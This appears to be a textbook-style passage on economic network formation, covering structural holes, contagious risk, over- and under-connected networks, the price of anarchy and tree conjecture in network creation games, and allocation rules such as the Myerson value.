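With three agents, α = 1, β = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, each agent chooses an effort of 0.83 and gets a payoff of 0.347 when there are no links. If agents 1 and 2 link, each raises its effort to 1.02 and gets 0.523 before subtracting the link cost. Agent 3 then faces more competition, so it cuts its effort to 0.80 and its payoff falls to 0.316.

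Agents can put in too much or too little effort for the group. In this example, agents without any links choose an effort of 0.83, above the best common level of 0.71, because they ignore the congestion they cause. In the complete network they choose 1.25, below the best common level of 1.67, because they also ignore how much their effort helps their partners.

Hiller proves that every equilibrium network is nested, meaning that if one agent has more links than another, it is linked to everyone the other is linked to. The star and the complete network are both nested. A planner who could choose both links and efforts would also build a nested network, but not necessarily the same one, so being nested doesn't make an equilibrium network efficient.

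### Bypassing a go-between

Outsiders can also lose when a link gives others a way around them. Jackson and Wolinsky show this in a version of the connections model where agents bargain over payments. In the line {12, 23}, agent 2 passes news between agents 1 and 3. If all agents have equal bargaining power, each outer agent pays agent 2 a third of the value it gets from the indirect news. With δ = 0.5 and a link cost of 0.3, the outer agents get 0.367 each and agent 2 gets 0.567. If agents 1 and 3 link directly, all three get 0.4. The outer agents gain 0.033 each, agent 2 loses 0.167, and the total falls from 1.3 to 1.2.

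Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), in *Structural holes in social networks*, build a full model around this motive. Their title refers to gaps between groups that a well-placed person can bridge. Any two agents joined by a path create a surplus of 1. They share it equally with every essential go-between, meaning an agent who lies on all paths between them. If there are two separate routes with no agent in common, the go-betweens compete their commissions away and get nothing. Agent i's payoff is

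u_i(g) = sum of 1/(e(i, j) + 2) over all agents j connected to i + sum of 1/(e(j, k) + 2) over all pairs j, k for whom i is essential − c·d_i

Here e(j, k) is the number of essential intermediaries between j and k. So agents have three reasons to link: to create surplus with more people, to earn commissions, and to avoid paying them.

These motives create both positive and negative externalities. A link that brings in a new agent creates surplus for many others, but a link between two agents who are already connected indirectly creates none. If two outer agents in a star link, they each keep half of their joint surplus instead of a third. Each gains 1/6 − c, the centre loses 1/3, and the total payoff falls by 2c, the cost of the link.

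For four agents and c = 0.1, three networks compare as follows.

| Network | Payoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Centre 2.20, outer agents 1.07 each | 5.4 |
| Line | Middle agents 1.72 each, end agents 0.98 each | 5.4 |
| Circle | 1.30 each | 5.2 |

The circle is pairwise stable. Nobody pays commissions, because two routes connect any two agents, but the group maintains one more link than it needs.

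Goyal and Vega-Redondo use a stricter test, which lets two agents add a link and cut others at the same time. The circle {12, 23, 34, 14} fails this test. If agents 1 and 3 link, while agent 1 cuts its link to agent 2 and agent 3 cuts its link to agent 4, they become the middle agents of a line. Each still has two links, but its payoff rises from 1.30 to 1.72. Agents 2 and 4, now at the ends, drop to 0.98. The total rises by 0.2 because the group has one fewer link to maintain.

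For large groups, very few networks pass this test. If c is between 1/6 and 1/2, the star is the only strict equilibrium. Above 1/2, the empty network is also an equilibrium, and the star remains a strict equilibrium up to c = 1/2 + (n − 2)/6. The star's centre earns far more than anyone else. With ten agents and c = 0.3, the centre gets 13.8 and each outer agent gets about 2.9. In the connections model, by contrast, the centre of a star often earns less than the others and wants to leave.

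The star is also efficient because it connects everyone with the fewest possible links. In large groups, competition for commissions therefore leads to great inequality but no waste, provided a network forms.

This conclusion depends on whether agents can trust each other to cut links. In the circle of four, agent 1 would get even more, 1.87, by forming the new link and secretly keeping its link to agent 2. Agent 3 would then get only 1.13, less than in the circle, so it has reason to refuse the plan. Goyal and Vega-Redondo show that if agents reject plans that a partner would gain by backing out of, a sufficiently large circle is an equilibrium at any link cost, even though its extra link is wasted. But they argue that such circles are fragile, because if one link breaks by chance, the resulting line can turn into a star.

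If agents can have only a limited number of links, no one can be the centre of a large star. Goyal and Vega-Redondo expect that several well-connected agents will form a ring instead, each linked to its own outer agents.

### Agents who see only part of the network

In all these models, agents know how a link will affect their position. *Bridging Network Gaps Under Limited Perception* (Cabau and Tenev, 2026) instead lets agents see only those within a fixed number of links. Agents want to be important go-betweens in the part of the network they see. An agent's contribution is the number of pairs of agents that would lose all connection if it left, and its payoff is its share of the total contribution. Links have no cost, and reaching more agents has no value in itself.

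In the line {12, 23, 34, 45}, agents 2 and 4 are each essential to three pairs, and agent 3 is essential to four. If everyone sees the whole network, agents 2 and 4 each get 0.3, agent 3 gets 0.4, and the two end agents get nothing. Agents 2 and 4 then gain by linking to each other and bypassing agent 3.

| Network | Payoffs of agents 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|
| Line | 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0 |
| After 2 and 4 link | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 |
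| After 2 and 5 link | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Agent 5 neither gains nor loses from the last link, so it agrees. Whatever one agent gains here, another loses. Cabau and Tenev prove that when agents see the whole network, at most one agent in a stable network has a positive payoff, and that agent gets the maximum of 1.

If agents see only their direct contacts, agents 2, 3 and 4 each believe they are the only go-between. Each has a payoff of 1 and no reason to bypass anyone. The end agents also want to become go-betweens, which agent 1 can do by linking to agent 4, and agent 5 by linking to agent 2. All five agents then have a payoff of 1, and the network is stable. But nobody is actually essential, because any two agents would stay connected if a third left, so all five would have a payoff of zero if they saw the whole network.

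When agents can see further, some networks stop being stable and others become stable. A circle of twelve agents is stable if they see one step and unstable if they see two. A network made of a circle of six and a separate complete group of six is unstable if agents see one step and stable if they see two. Stars are stable however far agents can see.

It isn't clear how well such payoffs measure welfare. They measure importance as the agent perceives it, so a link can harm an agent's real position without lowering that agent's payoff. They are more useful for explaining why agents form links than for judging the resulting network.

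### Contagious risk

Blume, Easley and colleagues, in *Network Formation in the Presence of Contagious Risk*, reverse the connections model, so that agents benefit from their direct links while indirect links only expose them to danger. Their main example is finance, where a firm that loses money on one failed deal may be unable to complete another, and the failure spreads to firms with no direct link to the first. Diseases and computer viruses can spread in the same way, as can arrests in a secret organisation if captured members reveal their contacts.

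Each link gives both partners a benefit a. Each agent fails on its own with probability q, and a failed agent brings down each partner with probability p. Those partners can bring down others in turn. An agent that fails gets no benefit from its links and suffers a loss b. If φ_i is the overall probability that agent i fails, its expected payoff is

u_i(g) = a·d_i·(1 − φ_i) − b·φ_i

Blume and colleagues study very large networks in which p and q are small. They assume that a is much larger than bpq, so agents are willing to link to a partner with ordinary risk, but much smaller than bp and bq, so contagion is a serious threat. The number of links per agent cannot exceed a fixed multiple of 1/p.

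If a failure spreads across each link with probability p, a failed agent with d links brings down about pd others. When agents have fewer than 1/p links, each failure causes less than one more on average, and the chain soon ends. Above this threshold, which resembles those in random graphs, a single failure can spread to many agents.

Blume and colleagues judge a network by the payoff of its worst-off agent rather than the sum of payoffs. The best achievable value is about a/p, which agents get from roughly 1/p links each at little risk. A network is stable if no agent gains by cutting all its links and no pair gains by adding one. Although stable networks lie only slightly further beyond the threshold than the best ones, their worst-off agent gets at most a small fraction of a/p, and this fraction shrinks towards zero as the assumptions about a hold by wider margins.

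This happens because the risk of failure deters new links only once it is high enough to cancel the benefit of existing ones. A link to agent j raises i's probability of failure by about pφ_j, and so its expected loss by about bpφ_j. Agent i refuses the link only if this loss exceeds the link's benefit, a, so φ_j must be at least about a/(bp). An agent with that probability of failure expects to lose b × a/(bp) = a/p, which equals the benefit of 1/p links. Some agents may be safer, but they must all be linked to one another, so the limit on links keeps the number of safer agents small.

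The change is abrupt. For example, if a = 1, b = 20,000 and p = q = 0.001, and agents in a very large network link to partners at random, the threshold is 1,000 links.

| Links per agent | Probability of failure | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2% | 459 |
| 860 | 0.7% | 715 |
| 950 | 1.7% | About 600 |
| 1,005 | 4.8% | Close to 0 |

The payoff is highest at about 860 links. At that point, another link would give its two partners about 0.85 each, after allowing for their own added risk, and reduce the payoffs of all other agents by about 1.7 in total. Because the partners still gain, agents keep adding links until there are about 1,005. That is 17 percent more than would be best, and at that number the links bring agents almost no net payoff.

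The structure of the network also affects how many links are safe. Blume and colleagues compare an anonymous market, where agents choose how many partners to have but not which ones, with a market of separate groups whose members deal only with one another. In the anonymous market, agents can't get a payoff above a/p, however many links they form. Groups slightly larger than 1/p can do better. At that size, an agent is caught in a large-scale failure only if a failure starts among the agents that contagion can link together and the agent is one of them, and both events are unlikely. In an infinite anonymous market, contagion can link so many agents that a failure among them is almost certain, so an agent only has to be one of them to be caught in it.

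Separate groups can also be stable, but all except possibly one are larger than is good for their members. These larger groups must be risky enough that agents in different groups don't want to link, but not so risky that members would rather leave. One group can be the best size because its members would refuse links to the riskier groups, but two such groups would link to each other. Judging a network by its worst-off agent therefore overlooks the few agents who may do well.

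The result is less gloomy when agents benefit from the number of others they can reach, directly or indirectly. *Network Formation Under Random Attack and Probabilistic Spread* (Chen et al., 2019) makes this assumption in a model where a random attack can spread along links. The number of links in an equilibrium network of n agents grows at most in proportion to n log n, far more slowly than the number of possible links. As long as it grows only in proportion to n, total payoffs grow with n², as they would without attacks. Once an agent belongs to a large component, further links let it reach few additional agents but still add risk. In the model of Blume and colleagues, every further link brings the same benefit as the first, so agents have much more reason to keep adding links.

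Models of interbank lending suggest that banks may lend too much in total while spreading their loans over too few borrowers, because they ignore how both choices affect banks with which they have no contract. Safer conditions can encourage banks to form so many more links that the risk of a general collapse rises.

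## Too few links or too many, and how much is lost

We would expect agents who ignore a link's benefits to outsiders to form too few links, and agents who ignore its harms to form too many. The connections model and the co-author model largely fit this pattern. Whether the pattern holds in general depends on how "too many" is defined and who must consent to a link. The size of the loss is a separate question, which computer scientists have studied with their own game.

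### Over-connected and under-connected networks

Buechel and Hellmann call a network over-connected if just removing some of its links would raise welfare, and under-connected if just adding some would. An efficient network is neither, but an inefficient one can be over-connected, under-connected, both or neither.

The four friends with δ = 0.5 give an example of each kind. At a link cost of 0.55, the empty network is under-connected, because adding three links can turn it into a star with a total payoff of 1.2. The circle is over-connected, because cutting one link raises the total from 0.60 to 0.95. A triangle with the fourth friend left out is both over-connected and under-connected, because its total of −0.3 rises to 0.3 if one link is cut and to 0.6 if the fourth friend links to one of the other three.

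At a cost of 0.3, the circle is inefficient because its total is 2.60, compared with 2.70 for the star. But it is neither over- nor under-connected. Cutting a link lowers the total to 2.45, adding a diagonal lowers it to 2.50, and further cuts or additions don't raise it above 2.60. To reach the star, the agents would have to cut two links and add a different one.

### Why positive externalities rule out too many links

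Buechel and Hellmann prove that if externalities are positive, no pairwise Nash network is over-connected. Suppose any set of links is removed from such a network, starting with one agent's own links. Losing these does not make the agent better off, because it could have cut them alone and had no reason to. Losing the rest, which are all between other agents, cannot help it either, because under positive externalities those links never harmed it. This holds for every agent, so nobody is better off in the smaller network.

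Since nobody gains, the result holds for any welfare measure that never ranks a network higher when no agent prefers it, however that measure weighs one agent's payoff against another's.

Pairwise stability alone does not rule out over-connected networks, because it tests one link at a time. Suppose each of three agents gets 0 without links, −2 with one link and −1 with two. The complete network is pairwise stable, since an agent who cuts one link drops from −1 to −2, but all three would be better off with no links. Externalities are zero here, which the definition of positive externalities allows. Buechel and Hellmann exclude such cases by assuming concave payoffs, meaning that a link is never worth more to an agent who already has more links. Pairwise stable and pairwise Nash networks are then the same. Buechel and Hellmann also show that payoffs in the connections model are concave even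 when values and costs differ from pair to pair, so no pairwise stable network in that model is over-connected.

In any model that meets these conditions, the complete network is efficient if it is stable, because every other network is part of it. If the empty network is the only efficient one, no other network can be stable, because removing all its links would raise welfare. In the connections model, the empty network is the only efficient one once the cost of a link exceeds δ + (n − 2)δ²/2, so agents form no links above that cost.

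Stable networks need not have too few links. The complete network can be both stable and efficient, and when each link costs 0.3, adding links to the circle of four would only make it worse.

### The tetrahedron

Jackson and Wolinsky's sixteen-agent network is a harder case, because whether it has too many links depends on which of two reasonable definitions is used. Four agents sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a chain of two further agents joins each of the six pairs of corners. The network has 18 links, compared with 15 in a star of sixteen agents.

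With δ = 0.9 and a link cost of 1, the tetrahedron is pairwise stable. A corner agent would lose 0.13 by cutting a link. Two agents on opposite edges, five links apart, would each lose 0.17 by linking. Its total payoff is about 140.4, compared with 167.1 for the star. Jackson and Wolinsky call the tetrahedron over-connected, since it has three more links than the efficient network.

By Buechel and Hellmann's definitions, the tetrahedron is under-connected but not over-connected. Removing any of its 18 links, alone or together, cannot raise welfare. Adding a link between two agents on opposite edges would lower their combined payoff by 0.34, but it would also shorten paths for other agents, who would gain 1.61, so the total would rise by about 1.26. Buechel and Hellmann prove that such a link raises the sum of payoffs at every combination of δ and c for which the tetrahedron is stable.

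Both descriptions are correct. Jackson and Wolinsky compare the number of links with the number in the best network, whereas Buechel and Hellmann ask what one could achieve by only adding links or only removing them. The star needs fewer links than the tetrahedron because its links are better arranged. Its centre has 15 links, while no agent in the tetrahedron has more than three. To turn the tetrahedron into the star, the agents would have to cut at least 15 links and add at least 12.

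A planner who could redesign the whole network would end up with fewer links, but one who can only encourage or discourage links, for example through subsidies or taxes, should encourage them here.

A subsidy would not help in the stable circle of five agents at δ = 0.5 and a cost of 0.55, although it too has one link more than the star. All agents are already within two links of one another, so a new link would cost each partner 0.55 and only raise the value of the other's news from 0.25 to 0.5. Buechel and Hellmann say that many stable networks in the connections model are under-connected, as the tetrahedron is, but the circle of five is inefficient because of how its links are arranged.

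### Negative externalities and the power to refuse

The theorem has no mirror image in which negative externalities rule out too few links, because a partner can refuse a link that would benefit the group. Suppose a link between agents 1 and 2 would raise agent 1's payoff by 5 and lower the payoffs of agents 2 and 3 by 1 each. The externality on agent 3 is negative, but agent 2 refuses the link, so the network has too few links and the group misses a total gain of 3.

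Buechel and Hellmann therefore need more assumptions. They prove that a network that is stable with transfers is never under-connected if externalities are negative, payoffs are concave, and welfare is the sum of payoffs.

The proof starts from such a network and adds any set of links. Links that others add among themselves cannot help an agent, so the agent gains at most what its own new links would bring. By concavity, these links together bring no more than the sum of what each would bring alone. Adding up these limits over all agents counts each new link twice, once for each partner, so total welfare rises by at most the sum of the partners' joint gains. If two partners had a joint gain from a link, one could have paid the other to form it. Since they did not form it, no new link has a positive joint gain, and total welfare cannot rise.

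The proof uses all three extra assumptions.

- **Transfers.** In the example above, agent 1 could pay agent 2 anything between 1 and 5 to accept the link.
- **Concave payoffs.** In Bloch and Jackson's example without externalities, two of the three agents lose 2 from a first link and recover it with a second. Starting from the empty network, no single link brings its partners a joint gain, so the empty network is stable with transfers. The complete network has a higher total payoff.
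- **Summed welfare.** Suppose agent 1 has a payoff of 10 and agent 2 has nothing, and a link would change these to 7 and 2. The partners lose 1 between them, so no payment makes the link worthwhile. Someone who cares most about the worst-off agent would still want it.

If the two partners always agree on whether a link between them is worthwhile, the result also holds without payments, under ordinary pairwise stability. If agents could add any number of links without anyone's consent, a result as general as the one for positive externalities would hold for any reasonable welfare measure.

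In the patent race, the theorem gives a minimum number of links. Total payoffs rise with link number k + 1 whenever

c < ρ / [(ρ + 2k)(ρ + 2k + 2)]

Every network that is stable with transfers then has more than k links. With ρ = 1 and c = 0.03, the inequality holds for k = 1, where the right-hand side is 0.067, and fails for k = 2, where it is 0.029. The firms therefore form at least two links, which is the efficient number. Two is only a lower bound, and in the example with four firms they form all six possible links.

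In Goyal and Joshi's model of free-trade agreements, the theorem applies only to networks in which every country has at least one agreement, because payoffs are not concave otherwise.

### Measuring the loss

Computer scientists measure the loss by the price of anarchy, which is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any network. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is efficient, while a value of 2 means that self-interested agents can end up with a network whose total cost is twice the minimum.

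The measure works best when agents only have costs to minimise, and it can break down when they have payoffs. In the connections model with four agents and a link cost of 0.55, the only stable network is the empty one. Its total payoff is zero, so the ratio of the best possible total payoff to the stable network's is infinite.

Most of the results concern the network creation game, which Fabrikant, Luthra, Maneva, Papadimitriou and Shenker introduced in 2003. An agent can buy a link to anyone for a price α, without asking, and everyone can use it. Each agent wants to keep the following cost low:

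cost_i(g) = α × (number of links i buys) + sum of d(i, j) over all other agents j

This resembles Bala and Goyal's two-way model with decay, but every extra step adds the same amount to an agent's cost. An agent who cannot reach somebody has an infinite cost, so every equilibrium is connected, and agents cannot get stuck in the empty network as they can in the connections model.

To find the best network, count the costs of a network with m links. The links cost αm. Each linked pair adds 2 to the sum of distances, 1 for each partner. Each of the remaining n(n − 1)/2 − m pairs is at least two links apart and adds at least 4. The total cost is therefore at least

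αm + 2m + 4[n(n − 1)/2 − m] = (α − 2)m + 2n(n − 1)

A network reaches this minimum if no two agents are more than two links apart. When α is below 2, each added link lowers the total, so the complete network is best. When α is above 2, each added link raises the total, so the best network has only the n − 1 links it needs to stay connected. The star is optimal in this case because it has n − 1 links and no two agents are more than two links apart.

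The switch comes at 2 because a link between two agents at distance two saves each of them one step. The buyer counts only its own step, so it buys the link only if α is at most 1. The complete network is an equilibrium when α is at most 1, and the star is an equilibrium when α is at least 1. When α is between 1 and 2, agents may therefore settle on the star although the complete network is better. The lecture slides *Local Connection Game* (2024) show that the star then costs at most a third more than the complete network.

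When α is above 2, the star is both optimal and an equilibrium, so agents lose out only if they settle on another network. This can happen with as few as four agents. The line {12, 23, 34} is an equilibrium for any α of 2 or more if agent 2 buys the links to 1 and 3, and agent 3 buys the link to 4.

| Network | Links | Total cost at α = 3 | Total cost at α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 3 | 27 | 33 |
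| Line | 3 | 29 | 35 |
| Circle | 4 | 28 | 36 |
| Complete | 6 | 30 | 42 |

At a price of 3, the line has too few links. A link between its two ends would save each of them 2, but neither will pay 3 for it alone. At a price of 5, no additional link is worth its price, even to the group, and the line is inefficient only because its three links would be better arranged as a star.

No equilibrium of this game is over-connected, by the same two-stage argument. An agent has no reason to give up links it has bought, and links that others buy never harm it. All the loss above a price of 2 therefore comes from missing or poorly arranged links.

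### Bounds on the loss

Fabrikant and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy grows no faster than √α. The proof in the lecture slides first limits how far apart agents can be. Suppose two agents are 2k links apart. If one bought a link to the other, it would save 2k − 1 steps to that agent, 2k − 3 steps to the next agent on the path between them, and so on down to 1. These savings add up to k². In equilibrium, no agent gains by buying such a link, so k² is at most α, and no two agents are more than 2√α + 1 links apart.

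The last step is to show that short distances keep the total cost low. If the largest distance is d, the distance costs are at most d times those of the best network. At most n − 1 links are essential to keeping the network connected, and the best network also needs at least n − 1 links. If a buyer cuts any other link, the agents the buyer reached through it become at most 2d steps more distant. The buyer therefore keeps the link only if it leads to at least α/(2d) agents, which limits the number of such links.

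*The Price of Anarchy in Network Creation Games* (Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2012) shows a sharper bound: the price of anarchy is at most d + 1 when α is at least 2. At α = 100, no two agents in an equilibrium are more than 21 links apart, so its total cost is at most 22 times the minimum.

This bound is far too pessimistic when there are many agents. Demaine and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most 6 whenever α is below √(n/2), which is 100 for a group of 20,000. Every agent u must have more than n/(2α) agents within two links. Otherwise, u would reach more than α distant agents through a single agent two links away, and u would buy a link to that agent. Suppose some agent v is six or more links away from u. By linking to u, v would get at least one step closer to everyone within two links of u. Since v has not bought that link, there are at most α such agents.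 Their number can be more than n/(2α) and at most α only if α is above √(n/2), so when α is below √(n/2), all agents are within five links of one another.

Demaine and colleagues repeat this kind of argument over larger and larger neighbourhoods to show that the price of anarchy stays below a fixed number as n grows, provided α is below n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε above zero. Their formula for that number, 4.667 × 3^⌈1/ε⌉ + 8, gives 50 for ε = 0.5 and more than 275,000 for ε = 0.1. These are upper bounds, and nobody has found equilibria anywhere near that bad.

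For prices close to n, Demaine and colleagues can show only that the price of anarchy is at most 2^O(√log n). This bound grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as the n^(1/3) in the best earlier bound. For example, 2^√(log₂ n) is 16 for about 65,000 agents and reaches 256 only when that number is raised to the fourth power. They consider prices around n perhaps the most interesting, because the price of a link is then comparable to the total distance an agent has to cover.

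### The tree conjecture

Fabrikant and colleagues conjectured that the price of anarchy is constant at every link price. They had proved that if an equilibrium is a tree, meaning a connected network without cycles, it costs at most five times as much as a star. A tree has as many links as a star, so any extra cost comes from longer distances. They also conjectured that above some fixed link price, the same for all group sizes, every equilibrium is a tree, apart from transient ones that agents could drift out of. Together with the bound for trees, this second conjecture would have settled the first.

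This version of the tree conjecture is false. Albers, Eilts and colleagues, in *On Nash equilibria for a network creation game*, constructed equilibria with cycles at arbitrarily high link prices α in large enough groups. Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Müller later found one at α = n − 3, where n is the number of agents. Researchers therefore revised the conjecture to make the threshold depend on n, and it now holds that every equilibrium is a tree if α is above n.

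Albers and colleagues proved that all equilibria are trees from a threshold of 12n log n upwards. Mihalák and Schlegel replaced this with 273n, which removes the logarithm but is lower only for groups of several million agents or more. Later papers lowered the threshold to 65n and then 17n. Bilò and Lenzner reduced it to 4n − 13 in *On the Tree Conjecture for the Network Creation Game* (2017), and Dippel and Vetta reduced it to 3n − 3 in *An Improved Bound for the Tree Conjecture in Network Creation Games* (2021). Dippel and Vetta then established the current threshold of 2n in *One n Remains to Settle the Tree Conjecture* (2023).

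Expensive links make short cycles impossible, and the later proofs start from this fact. When α is above 2(n − 1), each agent on a shortest cycle buys exactly one of its links. At least one of these agents needs its link for the shortest route to at most half of the agents. If the cycle has L links, that agent could cut its link and go round the other way, which adds at most L − 2 steps to each of those routes. Cutting the link would save α and add at most (L − 2)n/2 steps in total. Since the agent keeps the link, L must be at least 2α/n + 2.

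Above a price of 2n, every cycle therefore has at least seven links. Dippel and Vetta then suppose that part of the network contains cycles and consider what its members could save by swapping links. They show that, if nobody wants to swap, this part would need more links than it has, so there are no cycles.

Dippel and Vetta describe 2n as a natural limit of this approach. At prices below 2n, an agent might buy two links in the same shortest cycle, and the argument about cutting one link fails. As of September 2026, 2n was still the best known threshold, so the revised conjecture remained unsettled for prices between n and 2n.

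The price of anarchy can be constant even if some equilibria have cycles. Àlvarez and Messegué proved in *On the Price of Anarchy for High-Price Links* (2019) that it is constant for α above (1 + ε)n, for any fixed ε above zero. They did so by showing that any part of an equilibrium network held together by cycles has at most a fixed number of agents. The rest of the network consists of trees attached to such parts, so distances don't grow too large.

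The results for the original game compare as follows.

| Price of a link, α | Upper bound on the price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 4/3 |
| 2 to (n/2)^(1/3) | 4 |
| (n/2)^(1/3) to (n/2)^(1/2) | 6 |
| (n/2)^(1/2) to n^(1−ε) | A constant that depends on ε |
| n^(1−ε) to (1 + ε)n | 2^O(√log n) |
| (1 + ε)n to 2n | A constant that depends on ε |
| Above 2n | 5, since all equilibria are trees |

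### Consent and the most distant agent

The loss can be much larger if links need mutual consent. In 2005, Corbo and Parkes studied a version of the game in which both partners must agree to a link and each pays α, using pairwise stability instead of Nash equilibrium. Demaine and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy in this version grows in proportion to √α for α up to n, and to n/√α above that. It is highest when α is around n, where it is proportional to √n. If the group becomes a hundred times larger and α rises in proportion, the worst stable network becomes about ten times worse relative to the best.

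The difference arises partly because agents can refuse links under the two-sided rule. Under the one-sided rule, an agent on the edge of the network can pay for a link to a well-placed agent and get closer to many others at once. The two-sided rule would require the well-placed agent to pay too, and that agent may gain too little to agree.

The loss also depends on which distances agents care about. In another version of the one-sided game, an agent's distance cost is the distance to the farthest agent instead of the sum of all distances. Schlegel (2026), in *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game*, shows that the price of anarchy in this version is not constant. At a link price of 1, there are equilibria with ever more agents n whose cost relative to the star grows roughly as 2^√(log₂ n). OpenAI's GPT Astra model found the proof.

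The construction starts from a network in which agents with nothing in common are all equally far apart, and places an extra agent in the middle of every link. The extra agents buy the links on both sides of them, and the others buy nothing. The network has so many agents in so many different positions that, whichever few links an agent buys, some other agent remains almost as far away as before. For an agent who has bought nothing, a first link brings the most distant agent at most one step closer, and one step is worth exactly what the link costs.

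Cost relative to a star grows very slowly with the number of agents. The smallest network in Schlegel's family has 59,280 agents and costs 3.3 times as much as a star. The ratio is 6.0 for the next network, which has about 120 million agents, and 11 for the one after that, which has more than a trillion. The equilibria are also fragile, because some agents are indifferent about buying a link and would buy it if the price fell slightly below 1.

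Dividing an agent's total distance by n gives roughly its average distance, so a price of 1 in this version corresponds to a price of about n in the original game, where that game's bounds are weakest. But Schlegel's networks are not equilibria when agents care about the sum of distances, and he calls the search for a growing loss at such prices the most important open problem.

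## Whether payments can make efficient networks stable

So far, agents have mostly kept the payoff from their position in the network. When four friends form a star at a cost of 0.55 per link, the friend at the centre gets −0.15 and cuts the links, even though the star's total payoff is 1.2. Dividing that total differently might persuade everyone to stay. Economists have looked for a general rule for dividing the total payoff of whatever network forms, and have also studied payments that agents negotiate among themselves.

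### Allocation rules

An allocation rule specifies each agent's share of the total payoff in every possible network. The shares may arise without intervention, for instance through bargaining, or a government may impose them through taxes and subsidies. They may depend on the total payoffs that other networks would have produced, since an agent can claim more if no other agent could replace it.

Jackson and Wolinsky ask whether any rule for dividing a network's value can always make an efficient network stable while meeting two conditions. Under anonymity, which Jackson describes as a type of fairness condition, an agent's share depends on its position and on the values of the possible networks, but not on who the agent is. Under component balance, the members of each component share exactly what their component produces, as long as components don't affect one another's value. Jackson argues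 for this condition on the grounds that a component that received less than it produced could break away and make all its members better off.

### The impossibility theorem

Jackson and Wolinsky prove that with three or more agents, no rule that meets both conditions makes an efficient network pairwise stable in every case. A three-agent example is enough to show this. A network with one link is worth 1, a network with two links is worth 13/12, and the complete network is worth 1, so the efficient network is a line such as {12, 23}.

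If only agents 1 and 2 have a link, component balance gives them the whole value of 1, and anonymity gives them 1/2 each. Agent 2 can always return to such a pair by cutting one of its two links, so it must get at least 1/2 in the line. In the complete network, anonymity gives everyone 1/3. Agents 1 and 3 have equivalent positions in the line and so receive equal shares, and they will link to each other unless those shares are at least 1/3. The line therefore has to provide

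1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 14/12

but it is worth only 13/12.

If agent 2 receives its 1/2, then 7/24 is left for each of the other two. They each gain 1/24 by linking to each other, but agent 2 loses 1/6, so the total falls by 1/12. The same conflict arises whenever two links are worth more than 1 and less than 7/6, not only when they are worth 13/12.

The theorem shows that no rule meeting both conditions works for every possible pattern of values. A rule may still work in particular settings, or if it drops one of the conditions.

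### Ways out and their price

The simplest solution is to divide the total equally among all agents, whether or not they have links. Each agent's share then rises and falls with the total, so nobody gains by changing an efficient network. In the example, each agent gets 13/36, or about 0.361, in the line, and would get 0.333 after adding or removing any one link.

This rule violates component balance. If only agents 1 and 2 have a link, they must give a third of its value to agent 3, who has contributed nothing. Even in the line, agents 1 and 2 would rather withdraw and split the value of a single link, which would give them 0.5 each. Equal division therefore works only where someone can collect from agents who would prefer to leave, which may be true of departments in a firm but not of a group of friends.

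Another way to make an efficient network stable is to let the payment rule treat agents differently. Jackson reports that Dutta and Mutuswami constructed a component-balanced rule under which at least one efficient network is stable whenever every network with links has a positive value. The rule is not anonymous in general, but it is anonymous on some of the networks that are both efficient and stable.

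A simpler rule for the three agents shows how this can work. Suppose agent 2 gets 5/12 of the value of a single link, and its partner gets 7/12. In the line with agent 2 in the middle, agent 2 again gets 5/12 and the others get 1/3 each, which adds up to exactly 13/12. Agent 2 no longer gains by cutting a link, and agents 1 and 3 no longer gain by forming one. The drawback is that agent 2 gets less than its partner in a pair solely because of its label.

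This rule makes only one of the three efficient networks stable. If agent 1 were in the middle instead, it would need 7/12, its share in a pair with agent 2, to keep both links. That would leave 1/2 for agents 2 and 3, who would get 2/3 between them in the complete network, so they would link if they could pay each other. Jackson and Wolinsky prove that no component-balanced rule, even one that isn't anonymous, can make all three lines stable when agents can pay each other to form links. They conclude that component balance, rather than anonymity, is the main source of the conflict. Dutta and Mutuswami's result qualifies this, because giving up anonymity is enough if only one efficient network has to be stable.

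Some settings have no such conflict. Jackson describes a rule that meets both conditions and makes an efficient network stable if the value of a network depends only on its shape and if, in some efficient network, every linked agent has at least two links. Circles and complete networks of three or more agents meet the requirement on links, but stars and separate pairs do not, so the result does not apply to the four friends.

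Dividing each component's value equally among its members makes the star stable at a cost of 0.55, and no money leaves the component. Each of the four friends gets 0.3. If the centre or an outer friend cut a link, the three friends still connected would get 0.1 each and the fourth would get nothing. A link between two outer friends would lower everyone's share by 0.15.

Jackson and Wolinsky show that, under equal division within components, an efficient network is stable if and only if it meets a condition on every link whose removal would split a component or leave an agent with no links. The payoff per head in the whole component must be at least as high as in either of the parts left by removing the link. The star satisfies this condition, and so do the separate pairs of the co-author model. The three-agent example violates it because a pair gets 0.5 per head, while the efficient network,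 the line, gets only 0.361.

### The Myerson value

Often nobody can choose an allocation rule, and partners bargain instead. Jackson and Wolinsky assume equal bargaining power, which means that both partners in a link gain the same amount from it. Extending a result of Myerson's, they prove that only one component-balanced rule, now called the Myerson value, has this property when components don't affect one another's value.

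To calculate it, imagine that the agents arrive one at a time in random order. Each receives the amount by which its arrival raises the value of the links among those present, and its payoff is the average over all possible orders. As a formula,

u_i(g) = sum of [W(g_S+i) − W(g_S)] × s!(n − s − 1)!/n! over all groups S that do not include i

Here s is the number of agents in S, and W(g_S) is the total payoff when g keeps only the links between members of S. W(g_S+i) is the same total after i joins them. The last factor is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

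Suppose three agents form the line {12, 23}, with δ = 0.5 and a link cost of 0.3. A single link is worth 0.4 in total and the line is worth 1.3. Agent 2 adds nothing if it arrives first, 0.4 if it arrives second and 1.3 if it arrives last, so its payoff is the average, 1.7/3, or 0.567. Agents 1 and 3 get 0.367 each. Without payments, agents 1 and 3 would get 0.45 each and agent 2 would get 0.4, so agents 1 and 3 each pay 0.083 to agent 2.

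These payments led agents 1 and 3 to bypass their go-between in the earlier example, which lowered the total payoff from 1.3 to 1.2. A direct link costs each of them 0.3 and gives each of them news worth only 0.25 more, so they would not have formed it without the payments.

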